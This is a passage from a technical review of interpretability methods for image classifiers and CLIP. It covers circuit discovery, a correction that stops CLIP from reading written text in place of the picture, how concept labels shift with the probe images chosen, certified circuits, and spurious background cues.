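Here $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds for the original photograph, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is what it adds for the filled-in one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. Suppose three components add 5, 2 and 1 with the zebra and 1, 2 and 0 without it. The full input is 8, and the input without the zebra is 3. If only the first connection is in the circuit, the input is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. The second component adds the same amount either way, perhaps because it responds to the grass, so including its connection in the circuit doesn't change the input.

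The program starts with all the connections and tests them one by one. It switches each connection to the filled-in version and checks the score of the correct class. If the score changes by less than a set threshold, the program leaves the connection out and continues with the reduced circuit. Each class circuit comes from 128 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Żukowska and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep accuracy above 80%.

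Vi-CD was compared with two methods from language-model research that estimate the effect of each connection from gradients. On a standard ImageNet transformer, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the connections. The better of the other two methods needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and the other did little better than removing connections at random. Vi-CD is slower than both because it has to test every connection at least once.

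The accuracy figure has a weakness also seen in the ski-resort experiment. It covers only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that raised the "zebra" score for every photograph would also appear accurate. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and showing that the merged circuit can tell the classes apart.

Similar classes had similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which was most similar to those for rifles. The researchers then traced circuits for telling two classes apart, and most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in both single-class circuits. Much of a class circuit may therefore be used for recognising objects in general.

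### Text that misleads CLIP

Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the circuit that makes CLIP classify a picture by the words written on it instead of by what it shows. This time the photograph with text was the original and the one without text was the replacement, so the circuit contains the connections through which the text affects the answer. They tried 29 words and traced circuits for 13 that often changed the answer. Writing a large "orange" on the image, for example, changed the answer to "orange" 56.5% of the time. "Projectile", which was not among the 13, never worked.

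Cutting the connections would also remove whatever else they carry. Instead, the researchers worked out the direction $v$ in which text shifts each component's output, on average, and subtracted that part:

$$h' = h - \alpha \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}$$

If the output $h$ is (3, 4), text shifts it along (1, 0), and the strength $\alpha$ is 1, the result is (0, 4). An output that points away from the text direction does not change.

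| Text added | Answer follows the text, before → after | Correct despite the text, before → after | Correct without text, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The last column shows the accuracy lost to the correction, which Rajaram and colleagues' test on traffic lights did not establish. The loss is small for the first two layouts and about seven points for the third. Even with the correction, accuracy on the altered photographs stays well below accuracy on clean ones. Applying the correction to the same number of random connections reduced accuracy about as much but protected far less against the text.

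That control also mattered in a second test, in which Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for weapons to stop CLIP from matching harmless photographs to captions with dangerous words added. Using the circuits reduced such matches from 11.7% to about 5%, but using random connections instead also reduced them, to about 9%. About 40% of the reduction therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

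### Content or route

Kim and colleagues' circuits and Vi-CD's show different things about the same network. Each node in Kim and colleagues' circuits is something a person can describe, such as green or roundness. But because Kim and colleagues average each feature over the patches, their circuits can't show that information about a wheel moved from one part of the picture to another, or which head moved it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a separate node for each position, but this makes the graphs much larger, and experts then have to sort through them.

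Vi-CD shows which parts of a network are connected, but not what information passes between them. A connection from one MLP to another carries hundreds of numbers for each patch, and the circuit doesn't show whether they represent stripes, legs or grass. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of analysis. *CIGMA* (2026) takes a step in that direction by scoring individual attention heads to find those that make a network rely on backgrounds.

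The two methods also differ in how they remove things. Kim and colleagues set a feature to its median, which is zero if the feature is active on fewer than half of the photographs. This removes one concept wherever it appears, but may leave the rest of the network with a combination of values that no photograph produces, as zeroing units does. Vi-CD takes each replacement value from a realistic picture. Mixing values from two pictures can still create odd combinations, since some components receive values from the picture with the zebra and others don't.

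Cutting out the object removes its colour, shape, texture and size together, so Vi-CD can't show which of them the network used. Vi-CD also misses any cue that stays in the picture. A bird feeder beside a hummingbird remains when the bird is removed, so the components that respond to the feeder add the same values in both runs, and their connections are left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for objects, not backgrounds. Graffiti on a freight car is removed along with the car, so components that respond to graffiti could end up in a Vi-CD circuit for freight cars without anyone noticing.

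## How far a circuit depends on the images used to find it

Vi-CD misses the feeder beside a hummingbird, but it might have found it with other images. Every result drawn from natural images depends in this way on which images are chosen, starting with the labels of single units.

### One classifier, two sets of labelled photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran network dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, first with 19,733 photographs from ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections belong to Broden and include outlines of objects and their parts.

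In the layer examined, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both collections. The main text reports that 60 of them received very different labels, but the appendix, which lists every unit, gives 69. The total depends on how different two labels must be to count, since the main text treats "runway" and "airplane" as similar.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU with ADE20k, then with Pascal |
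|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082, 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042, 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043, 0.201 |

The units could be polysemantic, with each collection revealing one of the concepts they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a concept's rarity limits its score. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and horses cover 0.02% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, even if the unit responds to every horse. Some concepts are much rarer in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. More of the 69 units may therefore be polysemantic than the check suggests.

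The results of two other methods depended just as much on the choice of images. One explains each scene prediction as a weighted sum of labelled objects. With ADE20k, it explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards, and with Pascal by playthings and roads. The other, TCAV, learns a direction in the network's activations for each concept. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Each direction still detected its concept well in the collection it was learned from.

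Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. To compare the ADE20k and Pascal image collections, they retrained the network's last layer on each to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so the ADE20k labels are probably the better guide to this network. But few collections have such detailed labels, so researchers rarely have much choice.

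Much smaller changes to the probe images also affect the labels. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise, typically about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and changed the labels of up to 28% of the units in the deeper layers.

Yan and colleagues tried their resampling method on a ResNet-50, drawing 100 new probe sets at random from the original one. Labels from network dissection varied less than labels from CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because network dissection also uses the location of the response. But resampling measures only the variation from random sampling within one collection. For example, every set resampled from Pascal would still show dogs in about 12% of its photographs.

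### Why circuits change with the photographs

Circuit discovery gives the photographs more ways to influence the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which studies language models, traces the variation to three features of any search for a small circuit. A component's importance differs between inputs, the method averages it over a limited number of inputs, and a rule then uses the average to decide whether to keep the component. If the rule keeps the 50 highest-scoring units, and the 50th and 51st have average scores of 0.31 and 0.30, replacing one photograph may be enough to swap them.

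But some of the variation between circuits reflects real differences in how a network processes different inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits in a language model. If an image network recognises crocodiles on land and crocodiles in water in different ways, two different crocodile circuits could both be correct.

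### Voting on random subsets

*Certified Circuits*, by Anani and colleagues, deals with the first kind of variation. Its procedure works with any discovery method, without access to that method's internals. For a class such as crocodiles, it works as follows.

1. Start with a set of photographs of the class. The vision experiments use 50.
2. Drop each photograph at random with probability $p_{del}$. At 0.6, about 20 photographs remain.
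3. Run the discovery method on the remaining photographs and record which units it chooses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 in the experiments) and calculate the share of runs, $p_u$, in which the method chose unit $u$.
5. Keep the unit if $p_u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if $1 - p_u$ exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise abstain.

With $\tau$ at 0.95, the program keeps units that the method chose in more than 95% of the runs and excludes those it chose in fewer than 5%. Because 1,000 runs only estimate the true share, a statistical test makes these cutoffs slightly stricter, so that all the decisions hold at once with 99.9% confidence. The final circuit contains only the units the program keeps, so it also leaves out those on which the program abstains.

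The repetition adds little computing time because the program computes each photograph's scores once and reuses them in every run. For one class in a ResNet-101, the repeated runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary circuit.

### What the guarantee covers

Anani and colleagues guarantee that a decision to keep or exclude a unit holds for every set of photographs within $r$ edits of the original. An edit adds a photograph, removes one or replaces one, and the radius is

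$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which gives a similar guarantee for programs that classify sequences.

Suppose someone replaces $r$ photographs. Each run drops all $r$ replacements with probability $p_{del}^{\,r}$, and the discovery method then receives exactly the photographs it would have received without the change. The replacements can therefore change a unit's share of the runs by at most $1 - p_{del}^{\,r}$. A unit with a share above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{del}^{\,r})$ is at least one half, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

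With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the guarantee covers any 5 edits. Five edits can lower a unit's share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, from 0.95 to 0.54. A sixth could lower it to 0.48, below a majority.

This calculation also shows a gap in the guarantee. The theorem states that if the program keeps a unit, it will still keep it after the photographs are edited, but the proof shows only that the unit will still have a majority. If the program were run again on the edited photographs, it would abstain on a unit with a share of 0.54, and the unit would drop out of the circuit.

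The vision experiments have a much smaller radius. With $p_{del}$ at 0.6, the formula gives a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 photographs. Raising $p_{del}$ to 0.9 would leave the discovery method about five photographs per run, often too few for a reliable circuit. Larger sets remove this problem. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with a radius of 59 did better than ordinary ones on every dataset tested. Even so, 59 edits change only about 6% of the set, so the guarantee does not cover replacing the whole set with another collection, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

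### Accuracy on shifted photographs

Anani and colleagues also tested whether circuits found on ImageNet work on different kinds of photographs. For 100 classes in a ResNet-101, they silenced every unit outside the class's circuit and measured how many photographs of that class the network still classified correctly.

They used four shifted datasets. OOD-CV, by Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), shows familiar objects in unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruption to ImageNet photographs, in this case blur. The other two come from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, and ImageNet-O shows things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 assigns to one of those classes with high confidence.

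The table gives each method's best accuracy over all circuit sizes and the share of units it kept at that point.

| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Units kept, ordinary → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |
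| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% → 42% |

Anani and colleagues summarise these results as up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 41% fewer units on shifted data. Both figures are relative, so the rise in accuracy from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A counts as 56%.

It is suspicious that a circuit does so much better than the network it comes from. As with Vi-CD, the scores cover only photographs of each circuit's own class. Silencing two-thirds of the units probably removes much of the evidence for other classes, so the circuit predicts its own class more often. Testing each circuit on photographs of other classes would show how much this effect contributes to the gain. The certified circuits are also not faithful in the usual sense, because on ImageNet-A the network is nearly always wrong and its circuits are nearly always right. The ImageNet-O scores are even harder to interpret because the photographs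 in that dataset have no correct ImageNet class. Presumably the scores measure agreement with the network's mistaken answer.

The gains also depend on the discovery method. The results in the table come from a method that ranks units by their relevance to the class. When Anani and colleagues ranked units by activation instead, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80% to 82%, and on ImageNet-A from 20% to 36%. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits never differed by more than about two points.

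The more direct test of stability was to trace the circuits again from the shifted photographs and compare them with those from ImageNet. The two versions of a certified circuit generally overlapped more than the two versions of an ordinary one, though on ImageNet-O the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds.

### Cues that pass the vote

For the African crocodile, the ordinary circuit included a unit that responds to birds. Certification removed that unit but kept units for features such as teeth, and the circuit's accuracy rose to 94%. For digital watches, the units on which the program abstained responded mostly to hands and wrists.

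A simplified calculation shows why the bird drops out. Suppose the discovery method chooses the bird unit whenever at least one photograph with a bird remains. If 4 of the 50 photographs contain a bird, a run drops all four with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. The method therefore chooses the unit in 87% of the runs, and the program abstains. If 10 photographs contain a bird, the share rises to 99.4% and the program keeps the unit. Real methods average over the photographs, so one photograph with a bird would seldom be enough, but a cue doesn't have to be in every photograph to pass. Water behind crocodiles would be in nearly every random subset, and no choice of threshold would remove it.

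Cues like these are common in ImageNet. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports 322 of them in 233 classes. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, or about 7 in a set of 50, which would be enough to pass in the simplified calculation. Neuhaus and colleagues then collected web photographs that showed a cue without the class's object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, including some with bees on the feeder.

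*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) had online workers judge five important units for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs spurious, including all five units for 15 classes.

Whether a circuit should include a spurious unit depends on the circuit's purpose. If the network uses water to recognise crocodiles, leaving out the water unit makes the circuit match the concept "crocodile" more closely but describe the network less accurately.

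### Remedies and their costs

Searching for cues by hand takes less time than it might seem. Neuhaus and colleagues split each class score into components and showed a labeller, for each of ten components, a feature visualization, five photographs and heatmaps of the active regions. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The visualizations helped the labeller judge whether a cue alone could trigger the class. For example, the one for the feeder showed no hummingbird. But the visualizations require a network trained to resist adversarial alterations.

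Another option is to look for photographs in which the cue appears without the concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels a unit using photographs that excite it together with similar ones that leave it below its average activation. Photographs of lakes without crocodiles are easy to find, but the approach doesn't work for a cue that never appears without the concept.

Test sets with unusual backgrounds do the same for whole classes. CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, contains 45 kinds of animal in both typical and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass, and CLIP does much worse on the unusual ones. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't explain this drop, and according to *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), animals on rare backgrounds are often camouflaged and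 hard even for people to find. Images of unusual combinations are also scarce. The 2024 paper's test set of them, such as a volleyball on snow, has 226 images for a group of 15 classes. That is about 15 per class, far fewer than the 50 from which Anani and colleagues trace a circuit.

Editing photographs gets around the scarcity. *ForAug* (2025), the source of the filled-in photographs that Żukowska and colleagues used, also pastes the cut-out objects onto other backgrounds. These versions could be useful too, because a circuit traced from crocodiles on many backgrounds should no longer depend on water. But every edited picture relies on a segmentation model and an inpainting model, whose mistakes could become cues themselves.

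Fully generated images give the most control over realistic scenes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses them to vary the weather in gradual steps. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on these images than on OOD-CV at every strength of the weather effect, which suggests that OOD-CV's real photographs differ in more than the weather. But networks respond differently to generated images than to real ones. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared InceptionV3's activations on scene photographs and on Stable Diffusion versions of them. When the generated pictures followed the structure of the originals, the real photograph produced the stronger activation in 68.1% of pairs. A unit could therefore be missing from a circuit traced on generated images of crocodiles only because the pictures are artificial. Drawn stimuli, such as the curves used to study InceptionV1, let a researcher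 change one property at a time, but only for concepts simple enough to draw.
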